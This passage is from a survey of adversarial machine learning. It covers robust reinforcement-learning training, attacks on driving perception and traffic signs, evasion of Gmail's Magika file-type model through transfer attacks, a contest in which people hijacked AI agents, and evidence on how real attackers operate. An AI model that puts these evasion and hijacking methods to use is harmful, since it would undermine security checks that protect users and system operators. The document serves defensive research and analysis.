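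Li and colleagues compared four kinds of training on standard simulated robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. Each cell of the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under any of six attacks. "Worst-case training" trains the agent against the strongest adversary at every stage. BARPO, their method, uses a milder adversary that changes the agent's actions as much as it can, whether or not this lowers the return.

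| Robot | Standard training | Worst-case training | Penalty from 2020 | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training made the robots much harder to disrupt but reduced their ordinary return by 32% to 72%. For most users that loss would outweigh the added protection, because attacks are rare. The last two columns show that the loss is avoidable. Both methods kept ordinary returns within about 7% of standard training or improved on them, and did better under attack than worst-case training in nearly every case.

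Li and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to the training process. In their version of the problem, the same policy is best with or without an attacker, so robustness and ordinary performance do not conflict in principle. But a very strong adversary penalizes almost every small improvement the agent could try, so training gets stuck on an overly cautious policy. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of starting policies.

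BARPO's robots still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the most damaging attack. Results also varied widely between episodes. The walker's return of 2,699, for example, had a standard deviation of 1,192.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of the attack to the state instead. They give the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from badly distorted observations in open ground, but the same distortion on the bridge makes the task impossible, and an agent that always fails learns nothing. Their method limits the attack in each state so that a chosen fraction of the gap between the ordinary and worst-case returns remains achievable.

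On the half-cheetah, preserving 60% of the gap worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength, and training at random strengths gave broader but weaker protection. Under attack, the adaptive method did better than both, and it kept more of the ordinary return. The evidence is from one simulated task with three training runs per setting, so it supports the adaptive method in general more than any particular setting.

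### Guaranteeing a return

An attack that reduces a robot's return to 1,340 shows that the true worst case is no better than that. A certified lower bound would show that it is no worse than some figure. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this kind:

$$V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s) \;\le\; 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}\, D.$$

The left side is the return lost to the strongest adversary. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $D$ measures how far an allowed change can shift the agent's action probabilities, from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a complete shift).

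The bound justifies penalising $D$ in training, but it guarantees little in practice. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the bound multiplies $D$ by 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack could reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01, that is, if no allowed change shifts the probability of any set of actions by more than about one percentage point.

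A different approach adapts certificates from image classification. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier methods that treat an agent's possible actions as labels and train the agent so that a certifier can prove an attack will not change its choice. If the proof holds in every state of an episode, the attack has no effect and the agent earns its ordinary return. If the proof fails at even one step, the agent may take a different action and reach states that the certifier has not examined. If it fails at 20 steps with two possible actions at each, there are more than a million possible action sequences, and a guarantee on the return has to cover all of them.

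### World models and common tests

Some newer agents learn a world model, an internal simulator that predicts how the environment will respond to their actions. The agent compresses each camera image into a short internal description, combines it with a memory of earlier images, and learns how to act from the futures it predicts. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family of world-model agents on 20 simulated tasks, including pressing buttons, opening windows, balancing and walking. The attacker had full knowledge of the agent and could change every pixel slightly.

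Attacking the agent's memory, its predictions or its estimate of future reward could do as much harm as attacking its choice of action. Tests that look only for sudden changes in behaviour would therefore miss some effective attacks. Changing the images frequently or early in an episode did the most damage, probably because a false impression stays in the agent's memory and distorts how it reads later images, even after the attack stops. Lin and colleagues timed their attacks for moments when a mistake would be especially harmful, and this lasting effect would be a second reason that timing matters.

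Compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images before the agent saw them gave limited protection against adaptive attacks. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) judged smoothing more favourably in *RoAd-RL*, but they used weaker attacks that did not take the defences into account. They built a common set of tools for comparing attacks and defences, and ran 192 combinations in two simulators, one for landing a spacecraft and one for motorway driving.

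In the most harmful case without a defence, an attack cut a landing agent's score to 59% of normal, averaged over several attack strengths. Averaging the last three observations raised this to 75%. Other defences did more harm than the attacks. One of the driving agents kept its full score under attack with no defence, but only 15% to 17% with a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones. The detector evidently flagged ordinary changes in traffic as attacks, which deprived the agent of the current information it needed to drive.

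Two other results show how robustness scores can mislead. One landing agent scored better under attack than without it. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to poor training, since the agent was barely better than random and a little disturbance helped. One driving agent kept exactly 100% of its normal score under every attack and defence, including defences that badly distorted other agents' observations. This suggests that its driving hardly depended on its observations, in which case it was not robust in any useful sense.

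### Beyond the simulator

Nearly all of these experiments took place in video games or simulators. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but did not test this. Gleave, Li, Schott and their respective colleagues all used simulated robots. *ARB4WM* treats its tasks as stand-ins for industrial control and recommends further tests on more realistic simulators or real equipment before deployment. Zhang and colleagues, however, mention real-world experiments by Gu and colleagues in which an agent trained against an opponent.

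The clearest evidence from a system in use is the KataGo bot on KGS, which other people ran for the public to play against. The attacker's real goal was to win, and the expert did so with legal moves under ordinary playing conditions. Such attacks are unusually easy in Go because the rules give every opponent a turn, the program can be downloaded and studied in private, and losing does the attacker no harm. Someone trying the same against a self-driving car would have to practise on a copy of its software or on the road, where a failed attempt could injure the attacker.

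## Systems in service: when a wrong output becomes a successful attack

Most attack success rates measure how often a model gives a wrong output. The attacker usually wants more than that, such as to deliver a virus, make a car drive through a stop sign or get a fraudulent payment cleared. An attack succeeds at the system level when it achieves that goal against the whole deployed system, including the other software, the machinery and the people around the model.

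### A chain of conditions

Suppose someone emails a malicious file to an office. To do harm, the file has to reach the model that scans attachments, the model has to pass it as harmless, every other check has to miss it, and the recipient has to open it. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded, then the chance of system-level success is

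$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.027.$$

The attack fools the model 90% of the time but harms the office only 2.7% of the time.

Leaving out the condition about earlier steps can produce a large error. Suppose the other checks miss 5% of malicious files in general but 30% of those that fool the scanning model, perhaps because both were trained on similar data. Using the general figure would give a total of 0.0045, one-sixth of the correct value.

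The total can also be misleading when attempts take little effort. At 2.7% per attempt, an attacker who emails 10,000 similar offices can expect about 270 successes. Repeated attempts on one office may achieve less, because a check that always gives the same file the same verdict will keep blocking a file it has blocked once.

In a public contest run by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The agents ran on 13 leading language models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model, as Dziemian reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (2026).

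The probabilities in this chain also change as attackers adapt. In an earlier test, NIST found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks designed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the known ones.

Few experiments measure a whole chain. The tests of commercial voice agents and of injections from the public web, for example, each covered only part of one. Experiments with road signs and email attachments have come closer to covering a whole chain.

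### A car sees the same sign many times

A car photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches, so the share of images in which an attack works is not enough to predict what the car will do. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published attacks that alter a stop sign so that a detector misses it. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each of four detectors found them. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates and software for tracking objects, planning a route and controlling the vehicle.

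Across five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of images. The simulated car still stopped at the line in all ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles per hour.

The attacks worked poorly at the distances that mattered for braking. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop. At 15 to 20 metres from the sign, the detector still found it in 90.4% of images under one of the attacks. If detection in each image is independent, as it was in the simulation, the chance of missing the sign three times in a row is less than one in a thousand. The tracking software therefore always registered the sign before it was too late to brake.

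The highest success rate, 71.2%, was also misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and this detector rarely or never found even an unaltered sign in the farther ones. Its miss rate for the unaltered sign, averaged the same way, was 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and its other software, the share of runs in which it crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points, so the earlier results do not show that the car was safe. Like a non-adaptive attack on a defence, an attack designed only against a detector is a weak test of a car.

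### Published attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. Only two of the 30 combinations of attack and target succeeded, but an attack worked every time against one of the systems.

The 6.67% average is useful for judging how well academic attacks carry over to cars in general. It is a poor guide to the risk for an owner of the vulnerable car model, because an attacker who knows which car is coming can choose the attack that works on it. The study also used attacks developed on academic models, so its results do not show how well an attacker with a copy of a car's own software would do.

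The average is low partly because commercial systems often keep a recognised sign in memory for that stretch of road, even if the camera fails to detect it in later images. An attack meant to hide a sign must therefore work throughout the approach, because a single correct detection can defeat it, whereas an attack meant to make a false sign appear may need to work only once.

The study proposes separate measures of system-level success for hiding and appearing attacks, both of which take this memory into account. The principle is easiest to see in a simplified case in which the car takes $n$ images and one recognition is enough to fix a sign in memory. If $h_i$ is the chance that the attack hides the real sign in image $i$, and $a_i$ is the chance that a false sign appears in it, then for independent images

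$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i).$$

With ten images, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of them on average would hide it in all ten only 35% of the time. A false sign that the system recognises in just 10% of images would enter its memory 65% of the time. The appearing attack is therefore nearly twice as likely to succeed, even though the hiding attack works in nine times as many images.

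Consecutive camera frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. Even so, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observed that adversarial objects in video had an unstable effect, and a model's output could be close to what the attacker wanted in one frame and far from it in another. A system that remembers signs is therefore harder to attack by hiding a sign, since it can retain a sign detected in the frames where the attack fails, but it can also retain a false sign that was detected only briefly.

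The system's memory can also distort an experiment. If a researcher drives past the same place repeatedly, the system may display a sign it stored on an earlier run. Later experimenters have therefore moved the car away and cleared its memory between runs.

### Comparing the road tests

A test on a real car had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that people would see one number and the car would read another. They placed the printed signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert, drove past them at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, and recorded the output of the car's sign-recognition system. They had no access to the system's model. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

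Morgulis and colleagues selected these signs from about 1,500 they had generated. They tested the candidates indoors on a substitute model, kept about 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of viewing positions, and chose some of those by hand to print. An attacker could do the same, so the screening doesn't rule out a real threat, but the 40% applies only to signs that passed it. Before adding the screening, the researchers had expected fewer than 5% of signs to work on the car.

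Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how success is defined. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car read the intended wrong number or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which happened unexpectedly with some signs. They counted no reaction as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. In a test of hiding attacks, no reaction would count as a success, because it is what the attacker wants.

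In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) focused on creating false signs, using images that resemble advertisements or graffiti but that a recognition system classifies as traffic signs. They tested the images on cars from two leading brands. One car displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour and the other a warning about children crossing. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, with ten drives for each arrangement and the car's memory cleared between drives.

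The result fits the idea that appearing attacks are easier than hiding attacks, but it does not isolate the effect of memory, because the method also transferred unusually well between models. In a digital test, Ma and colleagues compared the method with an older attack that succeeded 98.6% of the time on the model it was designed for but averaged only about 5% on seven others. The new attack averaged 82.7% across all eight models. Poor transfer is probably another reason so few of the older attacks worked on commercial cars.

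The attack images also looked out of place to many people. When the researchers showed images to 121 people, 21% thought the new attack image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Only 41% thought the attack image was likely to appear in daily life. An attacker who left one beside a road for weeks would therefore risk having it noticed and removed.

In both road tests, researchers measured what the car recognised but not how it drove. Ma and colleagues studied braking separately in a simulator, where their false stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs. Three versions of older attacks never made it stop, because the simulated car recognised those false signs only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

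In at least one public demonstration, a misread sign changed the speed of a real car. In 2020 the security company McAfee altered a 35-mile-per-hour sign so that two Tesla models from 2016 read it as 85, and the cruise control accelerated, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. The cars used a Mobileye camera system that Tesla had stopped using in 2016, so the test provides little evidence about newer Teslas. It does show that the harm from a wrong output depends heavily on the software that receives it. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard is a nuisance if the driver sets the speed, but it is dangerous if the cruise control follows it automatically.

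Such tests remain uncommon. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that most earlier research either attacked a car's perception models separately from its driving or proposed detectors that need intermediate outputs, such as the outlines of recognised objects. Newer systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions may not produce them.

### Gmail's file-type model

Gmail shows more clearly how one model's error can affect a larger system, because Google allowed researchers to test the service itself. Running every advanced malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a scanner specialised for that type, such as one for PDFs.

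Magika is a neural network that identifies file types. According to Google's *Magika* page, it helps route files in Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing, and processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Its developers had warned that they did not design it to withstand attacks, but Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, realised that an attacker might evade Gmail's specialised malware scanner by attacking Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify file types. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another kind of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that is not designed to detect malicious PDFs. Google had published the weights Gmail was using, so anyone who downloaded the model could mount a white-box attack, which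 usually requires an unrealistic amount of access.

Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files when the researchers ignored whether an altered file would still open. When they required altered files to remain valid, and tested seven common formats, including PDFs and Office documents, the same success rate took 13 bytes. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always worked.

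The attack changed 13 bytes, a tiny part of a typical file. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so the change was just under 1% of the model's input, which is similar to the changes in many other adversarial attacks.

The 90% figure covers only the file-type error, which is one step in the attack. To test the remaining steps, Nasr and colleagues sent an altered malicious PDF between two Gmail accounts they controlled, with Google's permission, and Gmail delivered it. This was a proof of concept with a specially chosen file, and they do not report a success rate for delivery.

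The conditions also favoured the attacker. Popular antivirus programs did not recognise the original file, so it was unlikely to fail the initial check for known malware. Gmail uses other rules as well as Magika to choose a scanner, and the researchers had to prepare the attachment so that those rules did not apply. Those preparations might make a recipient more suspicious and could prevent the file from opening normally on some computers. The experiment shows that a file could pass through the whole filter, but not how often an ordinary criminal's attachment would do so or how many people would open it.

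### Keeping something secret from the attacker

Nasr and colleagues next tried to protect Gmail while leaving a version of Magika public. They assumed an attacker who knew the defence's general method and could collect similar training data, but did not have the private model's weights or any secret settings. This attacker would train substitute models and use them to prepare a transfer attack. They counted an attack as successful if the private model misidentified the file, whether or not Gmail would have delivered it.

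| Defence | Best result for the attacker | Accuracy on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Close to a white-box attack, with enough substitutes | Little change |
| Hidden preprocessing | More than 90% success, with enough substitutes | Little change |
| Adversarial training, up to 10 bytes changed | Near 100% success when changing more bytes than in training | 97%, down from 99% |
| Adversarial training, up to 15 bytes changed | Near 100% success when changing more bytes than in training | Below 90% |
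| Keyed preprocessing | 20% success with 50 bytes changed | Small fall |

Retraining gives the private model different weights from the public one, but training many substitute models removed most of this protection. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 35% of the time, whereas attacks that fooled many substitutes at once tended to fool the private model too. A different network design made transfer harder still, though an attacker could again improve the results by training substitutes with varied designs.

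With hidden preprocessing, the private model reads a different selection of bytes, unknown to the attacker. An attacker with a single substitute model did badly, but one who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different selections could raise the success rate above 90%. An adaptive attacker could do this with less effort by first sending test files and using the outputs to narrow down the possible selections. There were too few plausible selections for secrecy to protect the model against a well-funded attacker.

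The researchers also changed the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This hindered attacks prepared on the public model alone. But attackers who knew about the method could imitate it when training their own substitute models, which made their attacks more successful again.

Adversarial training protected the model only against changes of about the size it had trained on, and it was the only defence on the list that seriously reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97%, which tripled the number of errors. If the same rates applied to live traffic, Magika would misidentify an extra two billion files in every 100 billion. For a service of Gmail's size, that many extra errors would be hard to justify when an attacker could overcome the protection by changing a few more bytes.

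Keyed preprocessing worked best. It scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method, and the private model learns to identify files from the scrambled bytes. An attacker can scramble files in the same general way but does not know the key, so a change that fools a substitute model trained with one key usually has a different effect on a model trained with another. Even with 512 substitutes trained with different keys, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

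The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Google deployed the defence in Gmail, and the researchers say none of the attacks they described still works there.

This defence does not provide the security of full AES, which uses at least ten rounds. Each extra round made files harder for the model to identify, and accuracy fell sharply. The evidence for the defence is therefore its result against 512 substitutes, not AES's long record as a cipher. The secret is also harder to change than a normal encryption key, because the model must be retrained on the newly scrambled bytes.

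A real attacker can change thousands of bytes, not just 50, as long as the file still works. Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes as a rough measure of difficulty, and found that changing enough bytes, even at random, could make the defended model fail. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could test very large numbers of files on the private model, would also do better than one relying on transfer.

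The defence has the narrower effect of removing most of the advantage that attackers gained when Google published Magika, while leaving the public version available for outside research. The researchers suspect it works because file types differ so much that a model can tell them apart even after scrambling. The same method might ruin a model that depends on finer distinctions.

### Faults between models

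Magika's mistakes mattered because other software relied on its output. Evtimov and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, described this kind of dependence in 2020 after examining deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They had full access to the software and models, and they describe faults that an outsider testing a single model would have had little chance of finding. Their paper does not name the products or give success rates, so it cannot show how common the problems are.

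Evtimov and colleagues often found the weakness in ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might check whether a photograph shows a live person while another checks whose face it is. If the code accepts a strong match from the second model even when the first gives an uncertain result, a printed photograph might be accepted. Making either model more accurate would not correct the rule that combines them.

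Errors can also spread from one model to the next. When an early model fails to stop an invalid input, later models receive input unlike their training data and behave unpredictably. Evtimov and colleagues found that this could completely compromise the system. Even when it did not, the strange outputs could reveal information that helped an attacker find a better input. A test that gives each model only valid inputs would miss both problems.

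The surrounding system can also make an attack harder. The team seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even though they knew every component, including the models' weights and settings. They recommend that a system stop accepting inputs and revealing its responses after several suspicious failures, which would limit the number of attempts. This would be less effective against an attacker who can prepare on a private copy, as anyone could with Magika, or spread attempts over many accounts.

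The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the input reaches the model. An attacker who uploads an image to an online service controls every pixel, but one who wants to fool a camera has to put an object or a projection in front of it. Evtimov and colleagues argue that designers should choose input sources that are hard to manipulate, and compare the money and effort an attack requires with the attacker's likely gain. Three-dimensional sensors, for example, can still be fooled, but the objects that fool them are harder to make and easier to notice.

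Another safeguard is to check whether an input is genuine. A secure voice assistant should reject a recording, and a car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement. Evtimov and colleagues found that such checks were less robust than the models they protected, partly because there was less data to train them on. One standard collection for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, while a collection for recognising spoken commands had more than 65,000. It is also often unclear which inputs should count as invalid.

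Many of these checks are learned models, so an attacker may be able to fool them too. Evtimov and colleagues recommend using several models to check one another, but leave open whether a single input could fool both the main model and its guard. An extra model adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks as the main model. For example, a guard that misses only 10% of all attacks might miss 80% of those that fool the main model, and so stop only one in five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

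Repairing a known weakness in a model can take a long time, because other programs may expect its outputs to follow a particular pattern and may compare new outputs with ones stored months earlier. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that had to keep an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data. An attacker could exploit the old model's weakness throughout that period. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the main model unchanged at first and putting in front of it a separate defence that engineers can update as soon as they learn of a new attack.

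## What real attackers do and how much it should count

A defence that engineers can update quickly is only useful if they learn of new attacks. Little is publicly known about how criminals get past machine-learning systems, and much of the debate depends on one paper. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals mostly use simple tricks and have little need for the calculated attacks that researchers study. The team of six worked at two universities and at Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence. Most had attended a seminar that July where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

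### Why an attacker might not bother

Attackers take the cheapest route to their goal, and companies that fight spam have long worked on this assumption. Spammers abandon campaigns that lose money, according to Facebook's *Spam fighting scale recap* (2015). The company therefore raised spammers' costs by making developer accounts harder to get, and cut their profits by detecting spam sooner.

Even the cheapest route can be expensive. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* describes the site's attackers as well funded, with skilled full-time workers and networks of hijacked computers. The No Starch Press book *Practical AI Security* describes criminals who set up a fake hotel to break into the computer of an executive at an unnamed mining company. The book's guess is that this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the criminals stood to gain millions. The economic premise therefore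 rules out a calculated attack only if something cheaper works or the prize is too small.

Apruzzese and colleagues' next premise is that an easier attack usually works. The model is one part of a larger system, and an attacker can often go around it. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes attackers who did not need to fool a model because they exploited an ordinary flaw in Ray, software that spreads AI work over many computers. For seven months they could run their own programs on other people's machines, steal data and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to the victims of almost $1 billion. Prompt injection does fool a model, but it is also easy, since an attacker can do it by writing a sentence.

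The last premise is that known incidents involve simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" argues that researchers should model the whole system and count the resources an attack takes, including people's time. It also sees value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Research at the time rarely took this approach. Of the 1,549 papers accepted by the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

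### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

To find out what attackers were doing, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal information such as passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand.

The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found that the attackers had used low-effort methods known for decades, with no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient. The paper's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

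These pages can still be adversarial examples, however crude the method. The case study is good evidence that attackers evade deployed models and that simple methods are enough.

This finding is much weaker evidence that calculated attacks are absent, because the researchers looked only at pages near the decision boundary. Biggio and colleagues' attacker pushes the score as far as possible, so the detector would confidently pass the resulting page as legitimate and nobody would send it to the experts. The sample was also small. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and calculated changes were always recognisable, finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3% in the group they came from.

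The second case study describes Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers block bulk attacks, including attempts to learn about the detector by sending it many queries. All four layers mix machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and is not immediate, so a spammer may not know what triggered it or whether a model was involved.

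An attack that needs thousands of quick answers from a model would struggle here. A defence's design shows what attackers have to overcome, but it isn't evidence of what they have tried.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the third case study, a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector. The nine entrants received ten artificial phishing pages and faced seven versions of the detector, each harder to fool than the last. They had to alter the pages without changing how they looked in a browser. An entrant scored a point each time a version of the detector gave an altered page less than a 10% chance of being phishing.

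Four entrants scored the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers' testers had needed about 5,000, even with some inside knowledge. Brute force did badly, and one entrant made 110,222 queries but scored 3 points.

Apruzzese and colleagues compared query counts with submission times. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last of the top four to submit, while the third-placed entrant used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than on automated attacks. Counting queries alone would therefore misrepresent the attackers' effort, because it leaves out the time they took.

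The contest's rules encouraged this approach. The organisers broke ties in favour of whoever had made fewer queries, and the winners knew that a rival already had full marks with 343 queries. According to CUJO AI, this ruled out standard attack methods for them. A criminal without this limit might have chosen differently. The winning team also came from the security company Kaspersky, so its skill may not have been typical.

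Apruzzese and colleagues quote another view, that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common, rather than calculating an adversarial example. If so, most of the cost comes before the first attack, and a group that reused or sold the tool could spread that cost over thousands of attacks. Attacks that use calculated examples could then be rare for years and become common soon after somebody built a good tool.

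### What access outsiders have

How practical a calculated attack is depends on what the attacker can access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who worked with AI what outsiders could see and do. Each respondent answered for one project.

About a third of respondents (32.8%) said that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model's outputs, and 25.1% allowed no access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model itself and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. In 34.6% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but the model was private, which makes black-box attacks possible.

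The researchers also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries allowed | Respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |
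| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few respondents set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often too generous to the attacker, but their figures also show considerable exposure. An attack that needed 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about 24% of the systems, and one that needed fewer than 100 would fit those of between 28.8% and 44.4%.

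An attack that fits within the limit may still fail. Papers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for attacks on image classifiers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than the earlier papers had suggested.

Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and online groups for AI workers. Respondents were unpaid, and 70 left some questions unanswered. The sample leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6%, but that assumes a random sample, and these respondents volunteered. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, so an attacker might have more.

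The questionnaire asked whether anyone had got around the respondent's AI system, and how often, but the paper reports no count. It refers to "few found AI security incidents" in the group's earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). That survey was the first to estimate how many incidents had never reached the media. It concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents, though some respondents reported evasion. The public record is therefore incomplete, but the survey cannot show by how much.

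Respondents in 2023 also rated how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and spread evenly on both sides, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use. People who run these systems apparently have little idea whether they would notice an attack.

### Why few companies defend their models

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers, averaging 80 minutes each. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning. Only one had ever put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored a model for attacks.

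Some of the reasons were gaps in knowledge. Training courses rarely covered the subject, and several interviewees thought of security and machine learning as separate fields. One interviewee, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an adversarial example would require breaking into the company's internal systems, although any customer could have submitted one.

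Other interviewees had no time or budget for defences, or did not know who was responsible for them. One who worked on predictions for government finance said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, because errors cost it money. Interviewees also wanted ready-made defences in the software they already used, but did not know of any.

One interviewee, who worked for a defence contractor, gave a very different account of such attacks: "we see it all the time". The interviewee's team faced determined opponents and had colleagues who specialised in the subject. A single interview cannot show whether the team saw more attacks because it faced more or because it was looking for them.

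Mink and colleagues recruited their interviewees on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid them $89 each. The advertisement didn't mention security, so it didn't attract only people who already cared about it. But freelancers on the site tend to be young and male, and may differ from the staff of large companies with their own security teams. Interviews like these can reveal people's reasons but not how common each reason is.

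A company without defences may also be making a sensible choice. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. They argue that most companies have no immediate need to do so, because attacks are unlikely or ordinary security measures would stop them more cheaply. This argument justifies a company's inaction only if the company has considered the risk, and hardly any of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had.

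Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that those with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no significant difference.

With 12 people and at least six statistical comparisons, some apparent links could easily be due to chance. Neither cybersecurity result would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The participants had answered posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity or a notice to a university's alumni, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. For the academic side, the study surveyed students who had tried two security exercises about poisoned training data. The exercises interested them, but this is little evidence of what academic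 researchers think of evasion attacks.

### What a lack of recorded incidents shows

Collections of "real-world" attacks contain fewer real attacks than their size suggests. Tidjon and Khomh's *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) analysed 89 attack scenarios from public databases and the research literature. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) took 55 cases from the literature but only 12 from the AI Incident Database. In a 2023 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues point out that academics staged some of the best-known cases, without malice, to imitate real attacks or test real products.

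Mink and colleagues cite criminals who got past a facial recognition system to impersonate people in financial systems. That is an evasion attack, but the criminals may not have used gradients. There is little doubt that some attackers evade models, so the dispute is mostly about how they do it.

For a calculated attack to appear in a database, somebody has to notice it, work out how the attacker made it, and publish the finding. If the chance of all three happening is $r$ and there are $N$ independent successful attacks, the chance that none is recorded is

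$$(1-r)^N.$$

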